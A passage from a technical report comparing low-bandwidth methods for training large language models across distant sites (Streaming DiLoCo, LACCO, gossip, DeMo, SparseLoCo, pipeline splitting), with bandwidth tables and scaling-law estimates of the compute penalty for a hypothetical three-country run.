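new fragment = a × local version + (1 − a) × merged version

With a = 0 the site discards what it learned during the transfer, and with a = 1 it ignores the other sites. At a = 0.5, the loss rose by less than 0.2% even when the transfer lasted ten inner steps, though the researchers recommend at most five. If a large model takes about 5 seconds per step, five steps allow about 25 seconds for the transfer, so latency hardly matters even across an ocean. The sites don't have to receive the update at the same step, so their chips can differ somewhat in speed.

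The third change rounds each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the size. The receiving site adds the numbers at 32 bits to avoid accumulating rounding errors. The researchers saw no loss of quality. With more than two sites, though, ring all-reduce passes along partial sums, which the sites would have to round again or send at higher precision. The saving could therefore be smaller than the 4-bit format suggests.

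Douillard and colleagues simulated how fast a link would have to be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an interval of 100 steps and 4.9 seconds per step, they obtained these figures:

| Method | Link needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 391 Gbps |
| DiLoCo | 49 Gbps |
| With fragments in turn | 11 Gbps |
| With training during the transfer as well | 5.2 Gbps |
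| With 4-bit outer gradients as well | 1.1 Gbps |

DiLoCo alone cuts the required bandwidth only eightfold, although it communicates a hundred times less often, because plain DiLoCo pauses training for the whole exchange, while ordinary training can overlap part of its exchange with computing. Sending the data in fragments, one after another, reduces the requirement by a further factor of about 4.5, training during the transfer by about 2, and using 4-bit numbers by nearly 5. With all of these combined, the link can be about 350 times slower than ordinary training requires.

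The 400-fold reduction in total data in the Llama-sized example comes entirely from synchronizing less often and using fewer bits for each number. Splitting the model into fragments and overlapping communication with computation do not reduce the volume, but they allow the data to be sent at a steady rate over a modest link, which is what a developer leasing capacity between countries would want.

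The quality tests involved real training, but on small models. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.45 with both ordinary training and Streaming DiLoCo. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. At 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the losses were 2.25 and 2.26 respectively. Both comparisons used only two replicas. With four replicas, the billion-parameter model's loss rose to 2.47. Training of DeepSeek-V3 was only simulated. In the simulation, Streaming DiLoCo needed 4 Gbps to keep the chips almost fully busy, while ordinary training needed about 1 Tbps.

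### Using the whole interval for the transfer

Each transfer over the 2.7 Gbps link calculated for the Llama-sized run would take as long as the full 100 training steps. Plain DiLoCo would double the length of the run because it pauses training during each transfer. Applying each averaged update one round late would avoid the pause but harms learning. In tests with 500 million parameters, it raised the loss from 2.557 to 2.675.

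LACCO, published in November 2026, avoids most of that penalty by keeping two versions of the model at every site. The sites train one version for H steps while the outer gradients from the other are in transit, then switch. When an average arrives, every site uses it to compute the same new starting point, so the replicas don't diverge as they do when each site mixes in its own newer results. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues report a loss of 2.561 with this method, and a round on the 0.5 Gbps link took 54 seconds instead of 101. Each site needs extra memory for the second version, but much of that memory can be outside the AI chips.

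The loss figures come from an interval of 30 steps, and LACCO compared less well with DiLoCo at longer intervals. For a model with 134 million parameters and 75 steps between exchanges, LACCO's loss was 3.10 and DiLoCo's was 3.02. With exchanges every 30 steps instead of every 100, the Llama-sized run would need about 9 Gbps, still less than a tenth of one leased 100 Gbps channel.

### Gossip between sites

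All these methods rely on an exchange that includes every site. The exchange is only as fast as the slowest link, and one broken link can abort it. Gossip methods replace the full exchange with smaller ones, usually between random pairs. If site A merges with B in one round and B with C in the next, some of A's progress reaches C without direct contact. The replicas never become identical, but they stay close enough for their average to serve as the finished model.

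Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, NoLoCo, on models with up to 6.8 billion parameters. With 16 replicas of the largest model, perplexity on one dataset was 16.6 with NoLoCo, 17.3 with DiLoCo and 15.7 with ordinary training. The comparison slightly favors NoLoCo, because its replicas merged every 50 steps and DiLoCo's every 100. NoLoCo also sends the intermediate results of each step through randomly chosen replicas, which would be slow between continents. When 32 machines shared links of 100 megabits per second, a step took 15 seconds on average with NoLoCo, 62 seconds with DiLoCo and almost an hour and a half with ordinary training.

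Two methods from 2026 need no such routing. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026), each replica exchanges parameters with one or two random partners every 30 steps. With two partners, a 551-million-parameter model matched DiLoCo's loss with eight replicas (2.64) and did slightly worse with 16 (2.72 against 2.67). A site with a poor connection can take fewer inner steps so the others don't have to wait. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues combined pairwise exchanges with a full average computed in the background, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.60, close to DiLoCo's 15.52. Pairwise exchanges alone gave 15.83, but in a simulation where 5% of transfers failed, they continued without the restarts that a full exchange needs.

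For a developer with three or four large data centers, gossip would save little bandwidth. Each site sends one copy of its update to a partner, while ring all-reduce requires it to send at most two. With two sites, gossip saves nothing, because the random pair includes every site. The savings grow with the number of participants, so gossip is better suited to a decentralized run with dozens or hundreds of contributors. Such a run could merge its updates without a central server, although the participants would still need a common rule for choosing partners. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) instead uses a central synchronizer to merge the updates, but the sites no longer wait for one another.

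## DisTrO and other ways to send less data

DiLoCo and similar methods save bandwidth mainly by synchronizing less often. Other methods make each message smaller. Some of these still exchange data at every step, so the replicas never diverge, while others combine small messages with long intervals between them.

### Rounding, selecting and carrying over

Quantization means rounding each number to one of a few allowed values. A gradient of four numbers, such as 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, takes up 64 bits at 16 bits per number. If the sites agree on the values −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, two bits are enough to pick one of them, and a site can send 0.6, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in 8 bits. Every number still needs at least one bit, so rounding can shrink a 16-bit gradient at most 16-fold.

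Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest, along with their positions. A site that sends only the largest of the four needs 16 bits for the value 0.8 and two for its position. Discarding the other three would distort training. If the gradient stayed the same from round to round, only the first parameter would ever change.

Error feedback solves this problem. The site stores whatever it did not send and adds it to the next gradient. With the same gradient four times in a row, the exchange goes like this:

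| Round | New gradient plus leftovers | Sent | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8 (first) | 0, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8, −1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | −1.0 (second) | 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.6, −0.5, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.6 (first) | 0, −0.5, 0.9, 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8, −1.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 1.2 (third) | 0.8, −1.0, 0, 0.4 |

The small numbers grow until they are large enough to send, so their information still arrives, but late. Error feedback also works with rounding. In the quantization example, the first number lost 0.2, which the site would add to its next gradient.

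Sparse messages work poorly with ring all-reduce. The largest numbers are often in different positions at different sites, so the partial sum gains entries at each stop around the ring. Sites therefore usually send their whole messages directly to one another. This works much better for three sites than for a hundred contributors, each of whom would receive 99 messages.

### DisTrO and DeMo

In August 2024 the company Nous Research announced DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), a family of optimizers for slow connections. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens, using 32 H100 chips. Each chip received 86.8 megabytes per step, 857 times less than the 74.4 gigabytes in ordinary training. The final loss was also slightly lower, at 2.37 compared with 2.45 for ordinary training.

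The comparison overstates DisTrO's saving. The 74.4 gigabytes equals 31 complete 16-bit gradients, one from each of the other chips. Ring all-reduce would have needed only about 4.7 gigabytes per exchange, which makes the saving about 54-fold. The ordinary run also took only 2.5 seconds per step, so the chips must have had fast links between them. The experiment tested whether a model can learn from small messages, but not over a slow connection.

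The report's broader claims went well beyond this result. In the abstract, Peng and colleagues claimed a reduction of 10,000 to 100,000 times. In the text, they wrote that 1,000 to 3,000 times might be possible for pretraining and up to 10,000 times for later fine-tuning. They did not publish the algorithm with the report, and wrote that they did not fully understand why it worked. They also did not know whether the saving would grow or shrink with larger models. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO*, gives a lower figure than the abstract, 1,000 to 10,000 times.

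The README describes DeMo, which Nous Research published in late 2024, as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO". DeMo stands for Decoupled Momentum Optimization. As Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe it, a training step works as follows:

1. Each site computes a gradient from its own data and adds it to its own momentum, a running total that the sites do not synchronize.
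2. The software cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block.
3. In each block, the site picks the k largest of the 4,096 resulting numbers, sends them, and subtracts all or part of them from its momentum.
4. Every site adds up the messages, reverses the transform and makes the same change to its parameters.

The cosine transform, which the JPEG image format also uses, rewrites a block of numbers as a mixture of fixed wave patterns, ranging from flat to rapidly alternating. For example, if four neighboring numbers are all 0.5, the flat pattern has a strength of 1.0 and the other three have a strength of zero, so one number is enough to convey all four.

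DeMo selects the largest components of the momentum, whichever pattern they belong to, although descriptions of it often call them the "fast-moving" components. Peng and colleagues found that a random mixing of the numbers worked slightly better than the cosine transform, but they kept the cosine transform because it takes less computation. The benefit therefore seems to come more from letting each transmitted number adjust many parameters at once than from anything special about fast changes.

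The momentum also serves as error feedback, since whatever the site does not send stays in the running total. The site therefore doesn't have to store another number for every parameter. Because all sites apply the same update at every step, their parameters remain identical even though their momentum differs.

The researchers trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Training the smaller model with k = 8 sent 7.5 megabytes per step, 85 times less than ordinary training. Training the larger one with k = 16 sent 55 megabytes, 44 times less. Both models did as well as or better than ordinarily trained ones on three standard tests of language understanding. In these long runs, though, the researchers used recommended learning rates for AdamW, the ordinary optimizer, without tuning them further. When they tuned AdamW thoroughly in shorter runs,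 models trained with it learned more from the same number of steps than models trained with DeMo.

Two outside groups have reached similar conclusions. One of them, in *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), reimplemented DeMo for a small language model on two machines. AdamW reached the lowest validation loss, with several versions of DeMo close behind. Over a 100-megabit link, sending one number from each block of 128 cut the time per step from 11 seconds to 1, but sending 32 raised it to 21. The original DeMo required the whole model to fit on every chip. FlexDeMo removes that limitation by dividing each replica among neighboring chips and compressing only the traffic between groups. A developer with several data centers would need the same arrangement, and Peng and colleagues intend DeMo for a small number of distant centers, each acting as one large worker.

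*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 2.83 with DeMo and 2.69 with AdamW for a 512-million-parameter model. The published evidence supports large reductions in data sent with a modest drop in quality, for models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Nous Research has used DisTrO for larger models, including one with 15 billion parameters and later Consilience.

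### SparseLoCo: small messages at long intervals

Sarfi and colleagues wanted to combine DiLoCo's long intervals with sparse messages. Sending only the largest parts of each outer gradient made the model much worse. They suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum kept repeating the large changes it had already received, and that these outweighed the small ones.

SparseLoCo drops DiLoCo's outer momentum. Each site computes its outer gradient as in DiLoCo and adds 95% of the unsent remainder from earlier rounds. It then selects the largest numbers in each block of 4,096, rounds them to 2 bits and sends them. The sites average these messages and all take the same outer step. Changes that keep pointing the same way build up in the remainder until they are large enough to send, much as momentum would amplify them.

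Tests with the 512-million-parameter model support this explanation. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. When each replica kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every round, the loss stayed at 2.76. Leftovers without their largest parts can apparently provide most of the benefit of momentum.

The main comparison used eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. The percentages give the share of numbers sent:

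| Method | Synchronizations | Size of each message | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 163 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, every 15 steps, 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, every 15 steps, 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending about 890 times less data in total. Rounding the transmitted numbers to 2 bits gave the same loss as using 32 bits, but rounding them to 1 bit ruined training, with a loss of 4.79. The loss also rose, to 2.98, when the sites sent a random 3.12% of the numbers instead of the largest 3.12%.

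Long intervals between synchronizations still do some harm even with compression. With 50 steps between synchronizations, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.78 with eight replicas and 2.88 with 32, though it beat DiLoCo in both cases. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it beat DiLoCo narrowly, 2.36 to 2.37, while ordinary training reached 2.34. Several of the researchers work for Covenant AI, which has an interest in the method's success. Covenant-72B is the largest model trained with SparseLoCo.

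*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2025) instead adds DeMo's cosine transform to DiLoCo. In tests on a language model with only three layers, two replicas exchanged 14 times less data than with DiLoCo and reached nearly the same perplexity. Four replicas exchanged 8 times less data, but perplexity was 6% higher.

### The Llama-sized run with compressed messages

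The run divided among three countries, with 400 billion parameters and 8 seconds per step, gives an idea of what these methods would save. If messages grow in proportion to the model and each site sends its message to the other two, the figures from Sarfi and colleagues lead to these requirements:

| Method | Data each site sends per synchronization | Link if the transfer may last as long as the computing |
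|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16 bits | 1,070 GB | 1,070 Gbps |
| DeMo, every step, 0.78% | 16 GB | 16 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits, nothing left out | 267 GB | 2.7 Gbps |
| SparseLoCo, every 15 steps, 3.12% | 27 GB | 1.8 Gbps |

With SparseLoCo, the sites could synchronize almost seven times as often as in the 100-step case and still use a slower link. On a single leased 100 Gbps channel, they would spend about 2 seconds exchanging data for every two minutes of computing. DeMo would need 1.25 seconds on the same channel at each 8-second step, making the run about 16% longer if the chips waited. Nobody has tested either method on a model this large.

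### Splitting the model between sites

All of these methods are forms of data parallelism, which requires every participant to store and run the full model, as *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) explains. Someone with one consumer graphics card cannot do this for a large model. Pipeline parallelism avoids the requirement by splitting the model's layers into stages and placing each on a different machine.

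Each stage sends its activations, the numbers its last layer produces for each token, to the next stage, which sends back gradients of the same size. The traffic depends on the number of tokens and the model's width, which is how many numbers each layer passes on per token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. If a developer split such a model between countries, each link between stages would carry about 520 gigabytes in each direction per step of 16 million tokens. At 8 seconds per step, that requires about 520 Gbps, half as much as ordinary data parallelism.

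As models grow, computing time increases faster than the amount of data sent between stages. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. In their simplified model, a stage multiplies two n by n matrices and sends the result onward. The multiplication takes time proportional to n³, while the result contains only n² numbers. Doubling n makes the computing take eight times as long but the message only four times as large, so a link half as fast is enough. Data parallelism doesn't benefit, because the gradient grows as fast as the computing time.

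Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect by connecting chips over 500-megabit links and recording how much of the time they spent computing:

| Round-trip delay | Small layers (as in BERT-base) | Large layers (as in GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 82% |
| 50 milliseconds | 5% | 70% |
| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 60% |
| 200 milliseconds | 2% | 49% |

A delay of 100 milliseconds is typical between continents. The chips were V100s, which are several times slower than H100s. A faster chip would finish its work sooner and so spend a larger share of its time waiting for the same link.

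In an ordinary pipeline, one failed machine stops training. SWARM, a system by Ryabinin and colleagues, assigns several machines to each stage and routes each batch through whichever are available, giving faster machines more work. Training can continue as long as each stage has at least one working machine. The team used SWARM to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 400 cheap cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time. The model reused each set of weights in many layers, so it needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. Over about four weeks, its progress per step was similar to that of the same model trained with ordinary data parallelism.

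Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients because an error in an activation passes through all the remaining layers and can grow along the way, whereas an error in a gradient affects one update and error feedback can correct it later. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried three standard compression techniques on an eight-layer model, including keeping only the largest numbers. The model failed to train with any of them at the target compression of about 100-fold.

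A method from the company Pluralis Research, originally called Protocol Models, changes the model itself. It restricts certain weight matrices so that whatever the layers add to the activations lies within the same 40 directions out of 4,096. Each token also contributes a part outside those directions, which every machine stores in a table. A stage subtracts this part and sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096. The next stage adds the part back and reconstructs the original activations exactly. The software adjusts the 40 directions slightly about every 500 steps. The restriction could in principle limit what the model can learn, but the researchers saw no such harm in their tests.

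Their largest test used an 8-billion-parameter model with its 32 layers spread over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. Neighboring stages were always in different regions, connected by links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training ran as fast as on machines in one region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second, and 13 times faster than without compression. The chips were low-end L4s, which need less data per second than the chips in a large data center. If a 100-fold reduction also worked for the Llama-sized model, the link across each border would need to carry about 5 gigabits per second.

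Splitting can be combined with data parallelism by running several replicas of each stage and merging their weights from time to time. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis combined the two to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model in seven stages. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, a different 5% each time.

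### What a state would find at one site

Under data parallelism, every site has a complete copy of the model, so a state that seizes one site obtains the model but does not take it from the others. If the developer has split the model across sites, a single site may hold only a few layers, which cannot produce text on their own. Seizing that site would not give the state the whole model, but the remaining sites would lack those layers unless the developer had placed copies elsewhere.

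A company with a few large data centers has little technical reason to split its model between them. A full checkpoint of the Llama-sized model is about 4.8 terabytes, while 4,000 H100s have 320 terabytes of memory. Splitting the model matters mainly for decentralized runs, whose contributors own much smaller machines.

Even then, one party may be able to assemble the whole model, as Pluralis could have in the run that Avraham and colleagues report. They write that no single party ever has the full weights in their system, but Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages, averaged the weights in the others, saved the checkpoints and controlled who could join. A state with authority over the company would therefore have had an obvious place to send an order.

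A participant could also try to collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining until it had been assigned every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense. At regular intervals, neighboring stages change their weights in ways that cancel out. In the simplest case, one stage doubles its output and the next halves its input, so the model behaves as before. The real system uses random matrices and discards them afterwards, so stages copied at different times no longer work together. On models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left perplexity practically unchanged. Repairing a mismatched set by further training took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. The defense assumes that nobody controls more than a small share of the machines, and it does not protect against an operator that can copy every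 stage at once.

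## What spreading a run costs in compute and model quality

When a developer spreads a run across several sites, the model learns less from the same amount of computation because its replicas train separately. The run may also take longer because chips can sit idle while data travels between sites. The developer also has to pay for long-distance links and for engineers who can run a more complicated system.

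Poorer learning and waiting both increase the chip time a run needs, so they combine into a single efficiency cost:

efficiency cost = compute needed for equal quality, relative to one site / share of time spent computing

Suppose a spread run needs 1.25 times as much computation as a single-site run to produce an equally good model, and its chips are computing 95% of the time. It then uses 1.25 / 0.95 = 1.32 times as much chip time.

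A faster link removes most of the time that chips spend waiting to synchronize. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles and colleagues at Google simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B that took 26 seconds per step and synchronized every 100 steps. Raising the link speed from 2 Gbps to 34 Gbps increased the share of time the chips spent computing from 50% to 95%. INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the public internet, paused for about 7 minutes after every 38 minutes of training. But a faster link improves learning only if the developer uses it to synchronize more often.

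The engineering cost is the hardest to estimate. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google system in which the order of merges depended on chance delays, so repeating a run would not give the same result. Google's team built a log of every exchange so that it could replay a run exactly, and a procedure to make checkpoints saved at different sites fit together. Most of this work is needed only once, and a company that already operates several data centers will have some of the staff for it.

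### The DiLoCo scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a larger model will do. Charles and colleagues fitted such laws to DiLoCo and to ordinary training. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. They set the training data at 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found to make the best use of compute. For every combination, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models and at most four replicas.

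The table gives the ordinary loss and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss was higher or lower:

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
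| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas made the result worse at every size up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. The fitted laws for a model with N parameters express the same pattern:

| Method | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.129 × N^−0.0953 |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 18.768 × N^−0.0969 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 19.762 × N^−0.0992 |
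| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 21.051 × N^−0.1018 |

With more replicas, the first number is higher, which raises the loss. But the exponent is also steeper, so the loss falls faster as the model grows. If the laws hold exactly, DiLoCo overtakes ordinary training at about 2.5 billion parameters with two replicas, 4 billion with four and 10 billion with eight.

The researchers also fitted a single law for any number of replicas, M:

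loss = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

This version is convenient for replica counts nobody tested, such as three, but it assumes that each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by 0.8% at every model size. The measured penalty is smaller in larger models.

DiLoCo also raised the best batch size. At 2.4 billion parameters, the fitted laws put it at 2.4 times the ordinary figure with two replicas, 3.3 times with four and 3.5 times with eight. Because the total number of tokens is fixed, tripling the batch size cuts the number of steps to a third, so a developer with enough chips could finish sooner. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found less room for large batches. In its tests with 3.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss rose quickly as batches grew. Using Muon, a newer optimizer, instead of AdamW as the inner optimizer allowed batches two to four times larger.

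Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards. Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo at 4 and 16 times that ratio, with up to four replicas, and it compared with ordinary training about as well as before. They also varied the synchronization interval from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst result, and beyond that the loss rose with the interval, though less steeply for larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on the interval and the number of replicas but hardly at all on model size, so they recommend tuning it on small models, which spares developers from tuning it during an expensive run.

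### Converting loss into compute

A loss that is 1% higher sounds trivial, but it takes a lot of computation to make up. At six FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the total is

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Compute grows with the square of model size, so the ordinary law, in which loss falls as N^−0.0953, means that loss falls as C^−0.0477. To make up for a loss that is higher by a fraction g, a developer has to multiply the compute by

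(1 + g)^(1 / 0.0477) = (1 + g)^21

A 1% gap therefore costs about 23% more compute. With eight replicas and 2.4 billion parameters, the losses were 2.351 and 2.326, a ratio of 1.0107, and 1.0107^21 is 1.25. The same calculation for the other runs gives:

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.15× | 1.51× | 2.23× |
| 550 million | 1.03× | 1.17× | 1.42× |
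| 2.4 billion | 0.97× | 1.06× | 1.25× |
| 10 billion | 0.96× | 1.06× | not tested |

The method assumes the developer spends the extra compute on both a larger model and more text. Training the same model for longer instead would take somewhat more compute.

Values below 1 slightly overstate how much spreading a run over two sites improves the model, because the outer step also helps a single replica and a developer with one large site could use it too. Compared with a single replica that uses the outer step, the penalty at 10 billion parameters is zero for two replicas and about 11% for four.

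### Few large sites or many small machines

Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much. That figure is reasonable, because it falls between the measured values and the one predicted by the study's scaling law. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas needed 1.25 times the compute of ordinary training and 1.36 times the compute of a single replica. The single law for all replica counts gives 1.63, because loss scales with the number of replicas M as M^0.0116, which is equivalent to compute scaling as M^0.236.

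Epoch AI also estimates, by what it calls a naive extrapolation, that a run across 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times the compute. The calculation assumes that this multiplier is a power of the number of replicas. An exponent of 0.195 gives a multiplier of 1.5 for 8 replicas and 6 for 10,000.

| Replicas | Measured at 2.4 billion parameters, against one replica | Single law for all replica counts | Epoch AI's estimate, extended |
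|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06× | 1.18× | 1.14× |
| 3 | not tested | 1.30× | 1.24× |
| 4 | 1.15× | 1.39× | 1.31× |
| 8 | 1.36× | 1.63× | 1.5× |
| 10,000 | not tested | 8.8× | 6× |

The last row assumes more than a thousand times as many replicas as the study tested. If 10,000 replicas shared Llama 3.1's batch of 16 million tokens, each would receive 1,600 tokens per step, less than one of the 2,048-token passages Charles and colleagues trained on. The volunteers would have to form groups that synchronize more often, or use much larger batches. The estimate of 6 or 9 times is therefore only a rough sign that the penalty becomes serious.

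How much compute and model quality a spread-out run loses depends on the number of replicas, whatever their size. A data center with 4,000 chips on a fast internal network can exchange gradients at every step and act as one replica. A company with sites in three or four countries therefore stays at the top of the table, while a project that pools thousands of home computers is at or near the bottom unless it splits the model among them. The number of countries doesn't determine the number of replicas, since two neighboring countries joined by a fast enough link could share one and a single country could hold several.

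Adding replicas raises the loss, probably because their updates partly cancel out when averaged, but better methods may reduce this penalty. Thérien and colleagues found that replicas using Muon produced more similar updates than those using AdamW, and that the penalty grew more slowly as they added replicas. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports that a different merging rule lowered the loss of a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas by more than 2%. Charles and colleagues had measured a 2.3% penalty with eight replicas and a model of almost the same size, so a better rule might remove most of the penalty, at least in small models.

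Results from older or less carefully tuned systems are less favorable. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source version of the method, reports that several workers were at first less compute-efficient than ordinary training with a 150-million-parameter model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.52 with eight replicas and 100 steps between synchronizations, against 14.85 for ordinary training. By the conversion above, that difference corresponds to about 1.4 times the compute. The figure is rough because their text and settings differed from those behind the conversion, but it suggests that moving from 30 to 100 steps requires more compute.

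### The cost for three sites

If training were as efficient as at a single site, the three-country example run would take 93 days on 12,000 chips. Measurements at 10 billion parameters put the drop in learning efficiency for three replicas between those for two and four, so close to zero compared with ordinary training. The law for all replica counts gives 1.3 times the compute of ordinary training, so a reasonable range is 1.0 to 1.3 times.

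Both figures apply to synchronization every 30 steps. With 4-bit updates, each site sends 267 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 21 seconds on a leased 100 Gbps channel. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, they would lose 21 seconds for every 240 seconds of computing, or about 9%. Synchronizing every 100 steps would cut the loss to under 3% but probably make learning worse. Streaming DiLoCo would avoid nearly all this idle time.

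| Three-site run | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for equal quality | 1.0× | 1.3× |
| Time lost waiting | almost none | 9% |
| Efficiency cost | 1.0× | 1.4× |
| Length of the run | 93 days | about 130 days |

To finish in 93 days even in the unfavorable case, the developer would need about 17,000 chips instead of 12,000.

Rounding the updates to 4 bits raises the loss very little. Thérien and colleagues had each replica send pieces of its update directly to the replicas that add them up, which then rounded the totals once and passed them on. This avoids the repeated rounding that happens when updates travel around a ring. In tests with 416 million parameters and eight replicas, 4-bit updates did no measurable harm. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a 0.09% higher loss with a 2-billion-parameter model, equivalent to about 2% more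 compute. With 2 bits and no correction for what rounding discarded, the loss rose by 32%.

Extra compute would cost far more than the network. A learning cost of 1.3 means 8 million extra chip-hours, or $8 million even at a hypothetical $1 per hour. Three 100 Gbps channels at the Atlantic price would cost about $50,000 for the three months. The developer would therefore benefit from leasing several channels and synchronizing more often if this improved learning even slightly.

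### How far the results extend

The 10-billion-parameter runs each took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the compute in the three-site example. It is uncertain whether the penalty continues to shrink as compute increases to that level.

The four-replica results give some reason for doubt. The fitted laws predicted that four replicas would do about 0.4% better than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but in the actual run they did 0.3% worse. The difference in loss was 0.006 at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, so the penalty had stopped shrinking. Imperfect settings may explain this, because the researchers did not tune the two largest models. At 10 billion parameters, changing how they predicted the settings lowered the loss of single-replica DiLoCo from 2.103 to 2.086, a much larger change than the 0.006 gap.

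Thérien and colleagues trained at a larger scale, with 15 billion parameters and 305 billion tokens, or about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. With 16 replicas, MuLoCo (DiLoCo with Muon as the inner optimizer) matched ordinary AdamW training on standard benchmarks. This is encouraging, since a run across several countries would probably need fewer replicas. But a developer with a single site could also use Muon. At 3.1 billion parameters, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.128 with Muon and 2.145 with AdamW, a difference worth roughly 20% of the compute. A distributed run that matches AdamW may therefore still fall short of the best single-site method. At 15 billion parameters, the researchers tested only one and 16 replicas, and used predicted settings.

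Across the smaller model sizes, Thérien and colleagues found steady improvement relative to ordinary training only with 16 replicas. With fewer replicas, the gap did not shrink consistently as the models grew, contrary to what Charles and colleagues had found. Thérien and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning, training text or the measurement of loss may explain the discrepancy.

The conversion into compute may also change at larger scale. The laws used above let the loss fall toward zero, but no model can predict text perfectly. Thérien and colleagues fitted laws with a floor of 1.711, and for ordinary AdamW training the distance above that floor shrinks as C^−0.195. Extending this from their 3.1-billion-parameter run to the compute of the three-site example gives a loss of about 1.77, only 0.057 above the floor. If four replicas still added 0.006, the compute needed to make up for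 it would be

(0.063 / 0.057)^(1 / 0.195) ≈ 1.7 times

Without a floor, the same gap would require only about 10% more compute. The higher figure combines two studies that used different text, and Thérien and colleagues think their floor is probably too high. It still shows that a small, constant gap in loss can take a lot of extra compute to close near the frontier. Even needing 1.7 times as much compute would lengthen the run from 93 days to a little over five months, which a determined developer might accept.

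Benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal a loss difference of 0.3%. Google's newer system, Decoupled DiLoCo, performed about as well as ordinary training on text benchmarks with eight replicas and up to 9 billion parameters, but it could still have been several percent less efficient. Epoch AI roughly estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of compute. This is evidence against a very large efficiency penalty, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to reveal a small one.

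### Mixture-of-experts models, unequal sites and later training

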